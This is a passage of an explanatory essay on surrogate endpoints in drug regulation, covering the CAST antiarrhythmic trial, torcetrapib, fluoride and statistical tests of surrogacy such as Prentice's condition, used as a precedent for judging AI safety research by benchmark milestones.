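# Surrogate endpoints in drug regulation as a precedent for milestones in AI safety research

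## What is a surrogate endpoint, and what does it have in common with a research milestone?

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers record in a drug trial in place of the result that patients care about. For example, a trial of a blood pressure drug may measure blood pressure instead of waiting to see whether patients have strokes. Regulators accept the substitute when they have reason to think that a drug that improves the measurement will also help patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 45 per cent of new drugs between 2010 and 2012 based on a surrogate, according to the FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*.

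Some surrogate endpoints have proved misleading, and regulators have spent decades working out which ones to trust and how far. AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, has a similar problem. Its funders and reviewers want to know whether a method will prevent harm later, but the evidence they have now is usually a test score.

### Endpoints, biomarkers and surrogates

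Most of the definitions here come from the *Glossary* (2016) of the Biomarker Working Group, which is run jointly by the FDA and the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency. An endpoint is a precisely defined variable that researchers analyse statistically to answer a particular question. A full definition specifies what the investigators assess, when, with which instruments, and how they combine several readings from one person. For example, a patient's score on a numeric pain scale twelve weeks after the first dose could be an endpoint, but "pain" alone is too vague to be one.

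A clinical endpoint directly measures how a patient feels, functions or survives. The evidence can come from the patient (a pain score), a clinician (a diagnosed stroke) or a set task (a timed 25-foot walk).

A biomarker is a defined, measurable sign of normal biology, of disease, or of the body's response to a treatment. Biomarkers can come from blood tests, scans, tissue samples and heart tracings. The working group adds that a biomarker "is not a measure of how an individual feels, functions, or survives." Patients can't feel their cholesterol level, for example. Doctors mostly use biomarkers for purposes other than replacing a clinical endpoint, such as diagnosing disease, picking patients for trials, and watching for early signs that a drug is damaging the liver.

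A biomarker becomes a surrogate endpoint when researchers use it in a trial in place of a clinical endpoint because they expect it to predict the treatment's effect on that endpoint. The word "surrogate" describes how the biomarker is used, so the same blood test can be a routine check in a clinic and the basis for a drug's approval.

Surrogate endpoints can be confused with intermediate clinical endpoints, which do measure how the patient feels or functions, but at an earlier point than death or irreversible harm. Even the people who maintain these terms do not always apply them consistently. The working group's examples of intermediate clinical endpoints include exercise tolerance in heart failure and delay of delivery in women at risk of giving birth too early. But FDA's public list of accepted markers, the *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, includes delivery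 before 37 weeks as a surrogate.

### Three grades of surrogate

US regulators sort surrogates by how much evidence ties them to the clinical endpoint.

A candidate surrogate is one that researchers are still evaluating. HDL, or "good," cholesterol was an example in 2010, when the Institute of Medicine published *Evaluation of Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints in Chronic Disease*. Laboratories could measure HDL well and doctors found it useful for estimating a person's risk, but the institute judged that HDL's biological role was not fully understood and that the data did not support its use as a surrogate.

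A reasonably likely surrogate has a strong rationale, from biology or from patterns of disease in populations, but too little trial data to show that it predicts clinical benefit. The working group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) gives an example from tuberculosis. After six months of treatment, a laboratory tries to grow the bacteria from what the patient coughs up. If nothing grows, the infection has probably cleared, and the FDA has approved tuberculosis drugs based on this test.

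A validated surrogate has a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that an effect on the marker predicts a specific benefit. Blood pressure is the standard example. Many trials, with many kinds of drug, have found that lowering systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) lowers the risk of stroke.

The variety of drugs in the blood pressure trials matters because a marker that is reliable for one type of treatment may not be for another. The FDA's list of accepted markers calls blood pressure "mechanism agnostic", meaning that its value as a marker does not depend on how a drug lowers it. In 2010 the Institute of Medicine accepted LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, as a surrogate for some cardiovascular outcomes when the treatment was a statin, but declined to extend this to every other drug, food or supplement that lowers it. The FDA likewise accepts markers case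 by case, depending on the disease, the patients and the way the drug works.

A surrogate's grade determines which kind of approval it can support. A validated surrogate can support regular approval without further study of the clinical benefit. A reasonably likely surrogate can support only accelerated approval, after which the company must verify the benefit in a confirmatory trial. A candidate surrogate supports neither.

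A marker that tracks a disease closely can still be a bad surrogate. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack strongly predict sudden death, yet three drugs that suppressed them increased mortality, according to the FDA-NIH group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016).

### How a trial counts benefit

In a randomised trial, investigators assign patients at random to receive either the new treatment or a placebo or existing treatment. The groups then differ systematically only in treatment, so a later difference between them is due to either the drug or chance. Without randomisation, the difference might instead come from healthier volunteers, better scanners or better nursing, which are among the confounders that FDA's *Clinical Trial Endpoints for the Approval of Cancer Drugs and Biologics* (2018) warns about. Cancer trials mostly report two lengths of time. Overall survival runs from randomisation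 to death from any cause. Progression-free survival runs from randomisation until the tumour measurably grows or the patient dies, whichever comes first. Statisticians usually compare the groups using a hazard ratio, which is the rate of the event in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group. If 4 of every 100 surviving control patients die each month, and 3 of every 100 surviving treated patients do, the hazard ratio for death is 0.75. A ratio below 1 favours the treatment.

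A hazard ratio compares rates, so it does not show how much longer patients live. If death rates stay constant over time, a ratio of 0.75 adds two months to a median survival of six months and two years to a median survival of six years.

Overall survival is the measure that cancer specialists trust most. The FDA's draft guidance *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2025) calls it a gold standard and notes that it captures harm as well as benefit, since it counts deaths caused by the drug. Progression-free survival can be measured sooner and in fewer patients, but it depends on when the scans take place and who reads them, and it does not always track overall survival. Depending on the setting, the FDA may treat progression-free survival as a surrogate that supports accelerated approval, as a surrogate that supports regular approval, or as a benefit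 in its own right, since keeping a tumour out of the brain, for example, benefits the patient whatever happens later.

### Why not wait for the real outcome?

Often the outcome comes too late for a trial to measure. Hepatitis C damages the liver slowly, so trials instead check whether the virus is still undetectable twelve weeks after treatment ends. In cancers that grow slowly or that existing drugs control well, following patients long enough to show longer survival can be impractical.

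Rare outcomes create a different difficulty, because a trial must enroll many patients to observe enough cases. Suppose 1 patient in 100 has a stroke each year, and a drug prevents a quarter of those strokes. By the usual formula (80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level), a one-year trial needs roughly 22,000 patients in each group to detect the effect. Blood pressure, by contrast, can be measured in every patient. If the drug lowers it by 5 points on average, and the standard deviation between patients is 15, a trial needs about 140 patients in each group. These figures are illustrative, but this difference in trial size is why companies and regulators keep returning to surrogates.

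Waiting for clinical outcomes can also be unethical. Because good drugs for high blood pressure already exist, it would be wrong to assign thousands of patients to a placebo and count their strokes. Researchers can compare a new drug with an old one instead, but the FDA-NIH group notes that such trials may be very long, costly and perhaps infeasible. When a serious illness has no effective treatment, delay harms current patients.

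### Milestones and the final exam

People who fund research are also drawn to things they can measure soon. One well-known attempt to control this tendency comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977, wrote eight questions for anyone proposing a programme, and DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* says the agency still uses them. Proposers have to explain what they are trying to do, without jargon. They also have to explain how people do it today and where current practice falls short, what is new in their approach, who cares, what the risks are, what it will cost and how long it will take. The last question is: "What are the mid-term and final 'exams' to check for success?"

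The Learning Agency's *Does the Heilmeier Catechism Need a 2.0?* reports that many other agencies modelled on DARPA have used the same list to choose programmes. UC Davis' *Eight questions of Heilmeier Catechism*, a guide for grant applicants, explains the eighth question as asking how the team will know at the end that it has succeeded, and how it will check along the way that the work is on course.

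The final outcome of some research programmes is easy to test. A team that promises a battery with twice the capacity at the same weight can weigh the finished battery and measure its capacity by discharging it. Before that, the team might build a single cell that reaches the target in the laboratory. That result is a proxy milestone, meaning an intermediate, measurable result that a funder uses to judge or pay a programme in place of the outcome the programme is meant to achieve. Any money or reputation the team receives for the cell before anyone has built the battery is provisional credit. If the full battery disappoints, everyone will find out within a few years.

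Safety programmes can set milestones fairly easily, but it is much harder to write a test for their final goal. For example, a team with a new way of training a chatbot to refuse help with building weapons can assemble a benchmark (a fixed set of test requests with a scoring rule) and report the share of requests the chatbot refuses before and after the training. The team's final goal is that the chatbot, once people use it, gives no meaningful help to anyone who would do harm with it. That includes users who word their requests in ways nobody has thought of and users who take care not to be noticed.

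All the reasons for using surrogates in medicine apply to AI safety research, and some apply more strongly. The systems that worry safety researchers most may not exist yet. The failures may also be very rare, and a clean record rules out less than people tend to assume. If a system completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 (the 95 per cent upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials). At that rate, a system that answers a million requests a day would fail about a thousand times daily. It would also be unethical to let a catastrophe happen in order to test a method against it.

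AI safety research faces two further difficulties that have no close counterpart in a cancer trial. Trial researchers can confirm a patient's death from a death certificate, but harmful help from a chatbot may leave no record that its developers can recognise. And if the feared outcome is a single event affecting a whole society, there is no second society to use as a control group.

With those cautions, the two fields line up as follows.

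| Drug regulation | AI safety research |
|---|---|
| Drug | Safety method, such as a training technique or a monitoring tool |
| Surrogate endpoint | Benchmark score |
| Clinical endpoint | Behaviour of the system in deployment |
| Confirmatory trial | Later test of whether the benchmark result held up |
| Withdrawal of approval | Withdrawal of credit |

The table is a hypothesis that the following sections test. A shared vocabulary could make the two fields look more alike than they are. The second row would be wrong if benchmark scores had no stable relation to behaviour in deployment, and the fourth would be wrong if nobody could run the later test. The last row looks the weakest. The FDA may withdraw an accelerated approval, and with it the permission to sell the drug, if later studies fail to show a benefit or the company does not pursue them diligently. A safety method needs no licence,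 so anyone who wants to withdraw the credit it has received has to persuade funders, reviewers and developers one at a time.

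## How did drugs that corrected the marker come to kill patients?

In the best-documented failure of a surrogate endpoint, the marker was the extra heartbeats that many people have after a heart attack. In the late 1980s about 200,000 Americans were taking drugs that suppressed these beats, and doctors assumed that fewer extra beats would mean fewer sudden deaths. In a randomised trial reported in 1989, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), patients who took either of two of these drugs died more than twice as often as patients who took a placebo.

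### Why doctors suppressed extra heartbeats

A normal heartbeat starts in the upper part of the heart and spreads down to the ventricles, the two large chambers that pump blood out. Sometimes a ventricle contracts early, on its own. Most people who have these premature beats don't notice them, but cardiologists worried about them in people who had survived a heart attack. A rhythm disturbance that starts in the ventricles can stop the heart from pumping, and the person dies within minutes unless someone restarts the heart.

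Premature heartbeats after a heart attack were a good reason to worry. Between 8 and 15 per cent of patients who recovered from a heart attack died within the following year, and about half of those deaths were sudden, according to the trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) noted in introducing CAST's final results, in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, that patients with more than 10 premature beats an hour died at four times the rate of other patients. Researchers had also concluded that the beats added to the risk in their own right and were not just a sign of a badly damaged heart, according to the registry entry for an earlier pilot study, CDEK's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study (CAPS)*.

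The argument for treatment was that extra beats predict sudden death and some drugs remove extra beats, so those drugs should prevent sudden death.

Two of the most effective drugs were flecainide, which the FDA approved in 1985, and encainide, which it approved in December 1986. The approvals covered life-threatening rhythm disturbances and some less dangerous ones that caused symptoms. Pharmacists filled 586,000 prescriptions for the two drugs in 1987 and 790,000 in 1988, according to FDA figures in the trade newsletter Pink Sheet's report *Bristol-Myers' Enkaid, Riker's Tambocor Will Be Indicated Only for Life-Threatening Arrhythmias* (1989). The manufacturers supplied the estimate of 200,000 users. Marketing contributed to the drugs' use. The cardiologist James Maloney wrote in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989) that advertisements in medical journals had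 played down the drugs' known risk of causing rhythm disturbances.

There was already some evidence against the argument. Researchers had run several trials of antiarrhythmic drugs in heart attack survivors, and only the beta-blocker trials had found a statistically significant fall in deaths. Beta-blockers slow the heart and have many other effects on it, so these results did little to support the theory about extra beats. The people who planned CAST could explain the other failures. The trials were mostly small, had not selected patients with frequent extra beats, and may have used the wrong drugs or doses. Side effects may also have led patients to stop taking their pills.

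These objections were all reasonable, but they meant that no existing result could count against the theory, and doctors kept prescribing the drugs while it remained untested. Testing it required a trial large enough to detect a difference in deaths, in the right patients, with drugs that clearly corrected the marker.

### A trial designed to give suppression its best chance

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), part of the National Institutes of Health, started with a pilot study. Its investigators randomly assigned 502 heart attack survivors to encainide, flecainide, moricizine, imipramine or a placebo, and followed each patient for a year. They showed that they could recruit such patients, adjust their doses and keep them on treatment, and that encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed the extra beats. They saw no major toxicity, but the pilot was far too small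 to detect an effect on deaths.

Enrolment in the full trial began in June 1987. Patients qualified if a portable heart monitor recorded six or more premature beats an hour, the beats caused mild symptoms or none, and their hearts pumped less strongly than normal. The investigators planned to randomise 4,400 patients and follow them for three years. The primary endpoint was death due to arrhythmia, and they also counted deaths from any cause.

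In a run-in phase before randomisation, each patient tried one or more of the three drugs until one worked. A drug worked if it removed at least 80 per cent of the premature beats and, according to the sponsor's page, NHLBI's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, at least 90 per cent of the short runs of fast beats. Patients whose premature beats increased, or who could not tolerate the drugs, were not randomised. By 30 March 1989, 1,727 of the 2,309 patients recruited (75 per cent) had passed. Half of these continued on the drug that had worked, and the other half received a matching placebo.

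Because of the run-in, every patient who entered the main trial had extra beats that responded to treatment. If suppressing them saved lives, it should have done so in these patients. The run-in also removed anyone who reacted badly in the first weeks, which would tend to make the drugs look safer than they were.

The statistical plan reflected the same optimism. CAST's designers chose a one-tailed test for benefit at the 5 per cent level, which looks for a difference between the groups in that direction only, whereas a two-tailed test looks in both. DeMets and Friedman explain in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that proving harm was not the trial's main purpose, and that no monitoring board would let patients keep dying until harm was proved.

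CAST's monitoring board, a group of independent experts who reviewed the results while the trial was running, first met in March 1987, before any patients had enrolled. It asked for stronger evidence of benefit than originally planned (a one-tailed level of 2.5 per cent, which requires the same test statistic as a conventional two-tailed test at 5 per cent). It also added a boundary for harm, a threshold calculated in advance beyond which results in the wrong direction would be hard to attribute to chance. The board called the boundary advisory, and its members did not expect to need it.

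### Fifty-six deaths against twenty-two

The board first reviewed outcome data in September 1988, when 1,147 patients had entered the main trial. Its members had chosen to see the groups under the code names Drug X and Drug Y. There had been 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients on X and 19 among 571 on Y. The board decided not to break the code because it had only 22 events, about 5 per cent of the planned total, and the trial was meant to study long-term use.

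In hindsight, that result had already crossed the boundary for harm, but early data can be fragile because clinics report deaths late. When DeMets and Friedman recount all the deaths that had happened by that date, the figures become 10 against 22, which is worrying but short of the boundary. If the board had stopped the trial in September, its evidence would have weakened over the next few months.

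By late January 1989 the gap had grown, and the trial's coordinating centre alerted the NHLBI. The board learned which group was which on 2 March and asked for checks, including a search of every clinic for unreported deaths. It met again on 16 and 17 April, found that the earlier figures had held up, and recommended that the investigators stop giving encainide and flecainide. The trial had recorded only about 15 per cent of the events expected in its plan.

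The CAST investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that August. Over an average of 10 months, 33 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide (4.5 per cent) died of an arrhythmia or survived a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 of the 725 taking a placebo (1.2 per cent). The relative risk was 3.6 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 8.5). There were 56 deaths from any cause in the drug group and 22 in the placebo group, a relative risk of 2.5 (interval 1.6 to 4.5). The intervals are wide because the board stopped the trial early and the numbers are small, but even their lower ends mean a 60 to 70 per cent increase in risk.

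Two years later Echt and colleagues published the final count, which included reports that had arrived after the stop.

| Outcome | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Death or cardiac arrest due to arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac death or arrest | 17 | 5 |
| Death from non-cardiac causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths and cardiac arrests | 63 | 26 |

Later accounts often give the last row as 63 deaths against 26, but those figures include eight patients whom doctors resuscitated, seven of them in the drug group. Excluding those eight, the count is 56 deaths against 25.

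The second row is odd because most of those patients died of shock after a new heart attack, or of heart failure, and a drug that only triggered fatal rhythms should not have affected either cause of death. Yet patients on the drugs had no more non-fatal heart attacks, fainting or heart failure than patients on placebo. The two groups differed almost entirely in how many patients died, and the investigators could not say how the drugs had caused the extra deaths.

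This helps to explain how so many doctors could prescribe the drugs without noticing the harm. Suppose a doctor had 30 patients like those in the trial, all taking encainide. Over 10 months about two would die, compared with about one without the drug. The doctor would know that people with damaged hearts sometimes die suddenly, and the patients' heart tracings would have looked excellent.

The patients in CAST were also at fairly low risk to begin with. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) reports a one-year mortality of 3.9 per cent on placebo, lower than in earlier studies of heart attack survivors. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, found the rise in deaths especially surprising for that reason. But low risk also makes the result easier to understand. Only 9 of the 725 placebo patients in the preliminary report had an arrhythmic death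 or arrest, so a perfect drug could have prevented only about 9 such events. The drug's own harm could easily exceed that, because every patient was exposed to it.

### The drugs outside the trial

The NHLBI announced the findings at a press conference on 25 April 1989, before any journal had published them. The same day, the manufacturers wrote to doctors. The FDA limited both drugs to life-threatening arrhythmias, which CAST had not studied, and Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, said only a small part of current use fell within that limit. Doctors were angry that their patients had first heard the news from television and newspapers. Maloney also set out the government's argument that telling doctors separately would have taken months, and that some patients might have died in the meantime.

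Nobody knows how many people the drugs killed outside the trial, and all of the figures here are extrapolations. In the preliminary report, mortality was 4.7 percentage points higher on the drugs than on placebo. If all 200,000 users had faced the same extra risk, the drugs would have killed roughly 9,400 people in 10 months. But many users were not like the patients in CAST. Some had life-threatening arrhythmias, and others were taking the drugs for rhythm problems in the upper chambers of the heart, so the true figure could be well below or above this. Higher figures also circulate, including one of about 50,000 deaths a year in the United States, but that one covers antiarrhythmic drugs in general, most of which CAST never tested.

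### Moricizine

The board did not stop the trial's third drug, moricizine, in April 1989. Moricizine suppressed extra beats less well than the other two drugs, so fewer patients had passed the run-in on it. Only 272 patients had been in that part of the trial, and their results slightly favoured the drug. For these reasons, and because moricizine differed pharmacologically from the other two, the investigators kept testing it against placebo as CAST-II.

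The CAST-II investigators looked for patients at higher risk, enrolling people between 4 and 90 days after a heart attack. They also randomly assigned patients to moricizine or a placebo for the first two weeks, the run-in phase. In the first trial, everyone in the run-in had taken an active drug, so when more patients died in that phase than expected, the investigators had no comparison group and could not tell whether the drugs were responsible.

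During those two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, against 3 of 660 patients who did not take it. The board stopped the trial in the summer of 1991. By then it also estimated that the main part of the trial had less than a 10 per cent chance of showing a benefit. In the long-term results, 49 patients on moricizine and 42 on placebo had died or had an arrest due to arrhythmia, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40).

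The CAST-II investigators concluded that moricizine was "not only ineffective but also harmful," as quoted in the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010). The evidence of harm is weaker than it was for encainide and flecainide. It rests on 20 events in two weeks, which the board weighed in light of the first trial's results. The evidence against any useful benefit is much stronger.

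CAST-II also suggests that a run-in can hide a drug's early harm. Under the old design, the 17 patients would have died or collapsed before randomisation, so the published comparison would have been 49 against 42.

### Four ways for a marker to fail

*Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), by the statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets, opens with CAST and reviews cases in which drugs improved a marker but patients did not benefit. Fleming and DeMets wrote that a marker must predict the effect of treatment, which they called "a much stronger condition than correlation," and they described four ways in which a marker that tracks a disease can fail to do so.

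The marker may not lie on the causal path to the outcome. For example, a heart attack leaves a scar that causes extra beats and, separately, fatal rhythms. A drug that removes the extra beats doesn't remove the scar, so just as many people die.

The disease may cause death through several paths, and the drug blocks only the one that runs through the marker. The others continue, so the benefit is smaller than the change in the marker suggests, or too small to matter.

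The drug may interrupt the process by which the disease kills while barely moving the marker. A good drug then looks useless to anyone judging it by the marker. Beta-blockers may be an example. Maloney noted that they improved survival after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing extra heartbeats, so anyone who judged them only on a heart tracing would have undervalued them.

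Finally, the drug may affect the outcome by a route that bypasses both the marker and the disease. A drug can prevent some deaths by improving the marker and cause others through an unintended effect, such as an electrical disturbance in the heart. The outcome depends on the sum of the two effects, but the marker shows only the first. Fleming and DeMets regarded this as the most important of the four.

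Two of the four mechanisms, a marker off the causal path and a drug that changes only one path of several, can explain why patients benefit less than expected. They cannot by themselves explain why treated patients died more often than untreated ones. Unless the extra beats were protecting people, which is hard to believe, encainide and flecainide must have done some harm that their effect on the beats did not reveal. The deaths in the moricizine run-in also suggest this, since they came within two weeks of the first dose.

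Fleming and DeMets said they could only speculate about which mechanism applied in each case, because nobody fully understood the diseases or the drugs, even in retrospect. Several mechanisms can also operate at once. In CAST, the marker may also have been off the causal path, but the trial cannot settle this because the drugs' harm would have hidden any small benefit from suppressing it.

They also explained that a trial can mislead even in the most favourable situation, where the disease has only one causal path, the marker lies on it, and the drug's whole effect passes through the marker. If laboratories measure the marker imprecisely, researchers may underestimate the drug's effect. If the drug changes the marker only slightly or briefly, they may overestimate it. Their example was the new HIV drugs of the mid-1990s, which substantially lowered the amount of virus in the blood but, in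 the data then available, only briefly.

### More exercise, lower cholesterol, more deaths

Quinidine, an older drug, showed a pattern similar to the one in CAST. It keeps the heart in its normal rhythm after doctors have corrected atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the upper chambers. Fleming and DeMets cite a meta-analysis that pooled six trials. After a year, 50 per cent of patients on quinidine still had a normal rhythm, against 25 per cent without it, but mortality was 2.9 per cent on quinidine and 0.8 per cent without it.

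Two heart failure drugs followed the same pattern, although they improved something patients could feel. Milrinone makes the heart contract more forcefully, and patients who took it could exercise for longer. In a trial, 29 per cent of patients on milrinone died, against 23 per cent on placebo. Flosequinan, which reduces the heart's workload, also improved exercise tolerance. The FDA approved it on condition that the company complete a trial of its effect on mortality. The relative risk of death in that trial was 1.43, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug. Fleming and DeMets acknowledged that being able to walk further is a real benefit, but they doubted that anyone could decide whether to take such a drug without knowing its effect on survival.

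Their cholesterol example separates the intended effect from the unintended one more clearly than any single trial. A meta-analysis by Gordon pooled 50 randomised trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, including diets, hormones and several drugs. On average, cholesterol fell by 10 per cent and deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9 per cent, so the marker predicted the effect on heart disease fairly well. But deaths from other causes rose by 24 per cent, and overall mortality was 1 per cent higher. These averages cover very different treatments, so they do not show that every way of lowering cholesterol is harmful. In a Scandinavian trial whose results had just come out, simvastatin, a statin, lowered cholesterol by 25 per cent and total mortality by 30 per cent.

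### Torcetrapib: two better markers and a higher death rate

Torcetrapib is a clear candidate for a drug that harmed patients in ways unrelated to the marker. It blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. This raises HDL cholesterol and lowers LDL cholesterol. People with high HDL have fewer heart attacks, so a drug that did both looked very promising.

*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports the results of the ILLUMINATE trial, which the drug's manufacturer sponsored. Investigators randomised 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk to torcetrapib plus atorvastatin, a statin, or to atorvastatin alone. After 12 months, patients on torcetrapib had 72.1 per cent more HDL cholesterol than at the start and 24.9 per cent less LDL cholesterol, and both changes were expected to lower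 cardiovascular risk.

The trial was due to follow patients for an average of 4.5 years. The investigators halted it in December 2006, after a median of 550 days, as NEJM Clinician reported. The hazard ratio was 1.25 (95 per cent interval 1.09 to 1.44) for a major cardiovascular event and 1.58 (1.14 to 2.19) for death from any cause.

The blood tests contained hints that torcetrapib also caused harm in a second way. Systolic blood pressure rose by 5.4 points, potassium fell, and sodium, bicarbonate and aldosterone rose. These changes fit together because aldosterone is a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt and lose potassium. Barter and colleagues also found a higher risk of death among treated patients whose potassium fell most or whose bicarbonate rose most. Rader (2007), in a commentary on the trial, judged that effects of this kind, unrelated to CETP, had probably contributed in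 important ways to the deaths.

Torcetrapib raised blood pressure, but the data do not fit well with that being the cause of the deaths. Patients whose blood pressure rose more had lower mortality than those whose pressure rose less, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010). Deaths from causes unrelated to the heart also increased. The finding about potassium is weaker evidence because the investigators devised that analysis after seeing the results. Barter and colleagues concluded that the mechanism was unknown and that they could not rule out harm from blocking CETP itself.

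If the harm came from a peculiarity of torcetrapib, another drug that blocked CETP without raising aldosterone might still help patients, and Rader thought this was possible. If the harm came from blocking CETP itself, then raising HDL this way is a bad idea even with a drug that has no other harmful effects. ILLUMINATE tested only one drug, so it could not distinguish between these explanations. It did show that a large improvement in both kinds of cholesterol does not guarantee a benefit.

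### Sodium fluoride: denser bones that still broke

Sodium fluoride illustrates what can happen when a drug changes one of the several paths by which a disease causes harm. People with osteoporosis lose bone mineral, and their bones break more easily. Fluoride raises bone density, so it seemed a natural treatment. In a randomised trial published in 1990, it raised density in patients with osteoporosis but did not prevent fractures.

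The most likely explanation is that bone strength depends only partly on density. It also depends on how the bone's mineral and protein are arranged. Osteoporosis can therefore lead to fractures in two ways, through lost mineral and through weakened structure. Fluoride replaced mineral without restoring the structure, and the new bone may have been of poor quality, in which case the drug also caused harm of its own. Fleming and DeMets included sodium fluoride in their list of surrogate failures, with bone density as the marker and fractures as the outcome, and their warning about speculation applies to this explanation too.

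A scanner measures how much mineral bone contains, but it can't distinguish well-built bone from badly built bone. Before fluoride treatment this hardly mattered, because naturally denser bone also tended to be stronger. Fluoride made bone denser in a way the body ordinarily does not, so higher density no longer meant greater strength. Bone density failed as a marker for this drug, but it later worked much better as a surrogate for other osteoporosis treatments.

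### Why the correlation gave no warning

Researchers had found repeatedly, in careful studies, that people with more extra heartbeats died more often. But they had studied people whose extra beats arose naturally. A calculation with invented numbers shows how little we can learn about treatment from such data.

Imagine 1,000 heart attack survivors. In 200 of them the attack left a large scar, and 30 per cent of these patients will die within a year. The other 800 have small scars, and 5 per cent of them will die in the same period. Scars cause extra heartbeats, which are frequent in 180 of the patients with large scars and 80 of those with small ones. Suppose the extra beats themselves are harmless.

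| | Patients | Deaths in a year | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent extra beats | 260 | 58 | 22 per cent |
| Few extra beats | 740 | 42 | 6 per cent |

Patients with frequent extra beats die at almost four times the rate of the others, about the same ratio that researchers had found in real patients. If everyone took a drug that abolished extra beats and did nothing else, the marker would be perfect in all 1,000 patients, but 100 would still die because their scars would not have changed. If the drug also caused a fatal rhythm in 2 per cent of the people who took it, about 120 would die. Nobody could have predicted either result from the table.

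Cardiologists knew about the first of these problems. They had compared patients whose hearts pumped equally well, found that extra beats still predicted death, and concluded that the beats carried a risk of their own. Some doubt remained, because this kind of adjustment accounts only for damage that researchers have measured. But even if extra beats did cause some of the deaths, the drugs could still have killed more people than they saved. The harm came from the drugs, and nobody in the studies of untreated patients was taking them. Following ten times as many untreated patients would have given a more precise estimate of the same correlation and no information about encainide.

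When a drug improves a marker associated with better survival but makes survival worse, statisticians call it the surrogate paradox. Detecting it requires comparing people who take the drug with a similar group who do not. Before CAST, the closest evidence came from small trials in which antiarrhythmic drugs had failed to reduce deaths, but doctors gave these trials less weight than the correlation between the marker and survival.

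## How can a marker be shown to predict what a treatment will do?

Testing a marker therefore requires randomised trials that recorded both the marker and the outcome. Statisticians have been designing such tests since the late 1980s. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, list more than thirty methods, most of them based on a few ideas. Statisticians usually write S for the surrogate, T for the true outcome and Z for the treatment, where Z is 1 for patients on the new drug and 0 for the other patients.

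### Prentice's condition

Ross Prentice, a statistician at a cancer research centre in Seattle, proposed the first formal test. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, reserved the word "surrogate" for a measurement with one property: testing whether the treatment changes S must also be a valid test of whether the treatment changes T. Checking this directly would take a large number of trials, so he proposed a condition that researchers can examine in one:

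f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S)

Here f(T | S) means the distribution of outcomes among patients with a given marker reading. The condition is that once you know a patient's marker, knowing which treatment they received doesn't help you predict their outcome any better. For example, if blood pressure is a surrogate for stroke, two people with the same blood pressure must have the same risk of stroke, even if only one of them needed a drug to reach it. The marker must also help predict the outcome, so f(T | S) must differ from f(T).

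Encainide badly fails this condition, because anyone predicting deaths in CAST from the heart tracings would also have needed to know which pill each patient was taking.

Prentice applied his condition to tumour shrinkage as a surrogate for death. The condition fails if a treatment has life-threatening side effects, because tumour shrinkage doesn't reflect the deaths they cause. Whether the condition holds also depends on which treatments researchers are comparing. Blood pressure readings might stand in for heart disease in a comparison of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a comparison of cholesterol drugs.

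His longest example was breast cancer screening, where researchers wanted to count diagnoses of "advanced" cancer instead of waiting for deaths. They would have to define "advanced" broadly enough that the cancers left out almost never kill anyone, but narrowly enough that screened and unscreened women have the same risk of dying after such a diagnosis. Each requirement makes the other harder to meet, and a definition that meets both may not exist.

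The condition is hard to establish even when it is true. In practice the test works only if the treatment has a detectable effect on T, and a surrogate is of little use in a trial that has already shown an effect on survival. In *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) ran into this problem with ovarian cancer data, where the effect on survival narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.079).

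A second difficulty is that the condition requires a difference to be exactly zero, which no trial can prove. Researchers can only fail to find a difference, which is more likely in a small trial than in a large one. Finally, investigators randomise patients to treatments, not to marker readings. Someone whose blood pressure is normal on a drug used to have high blood pressure, while someone whose blood pressure is normal without a drug may never have been ill. Comparing the two brings back the confounding that randomisation was supposed to remove.

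Prentice himself was "somewhat pessimistic". He pointed to the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which the treated group ended up with better blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol than the control group, but the expected difference in deaths from heart disease did not appear. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for people who write up trials, describes his criteria as "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice."

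### The proportion explained

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical validation of intermediate endpoints for chronic diseases*, replaced Prentice's yes-or-no condition with a quantity. Researchers estimate the drug's effect on the outcome twice. They first ignore the marker, which gives β. They then compare only patients with similar marker readings, which gives an adjusted effect, βₐ. The proportion of the treatment effect explained is

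PE = 1 − βₐ / β

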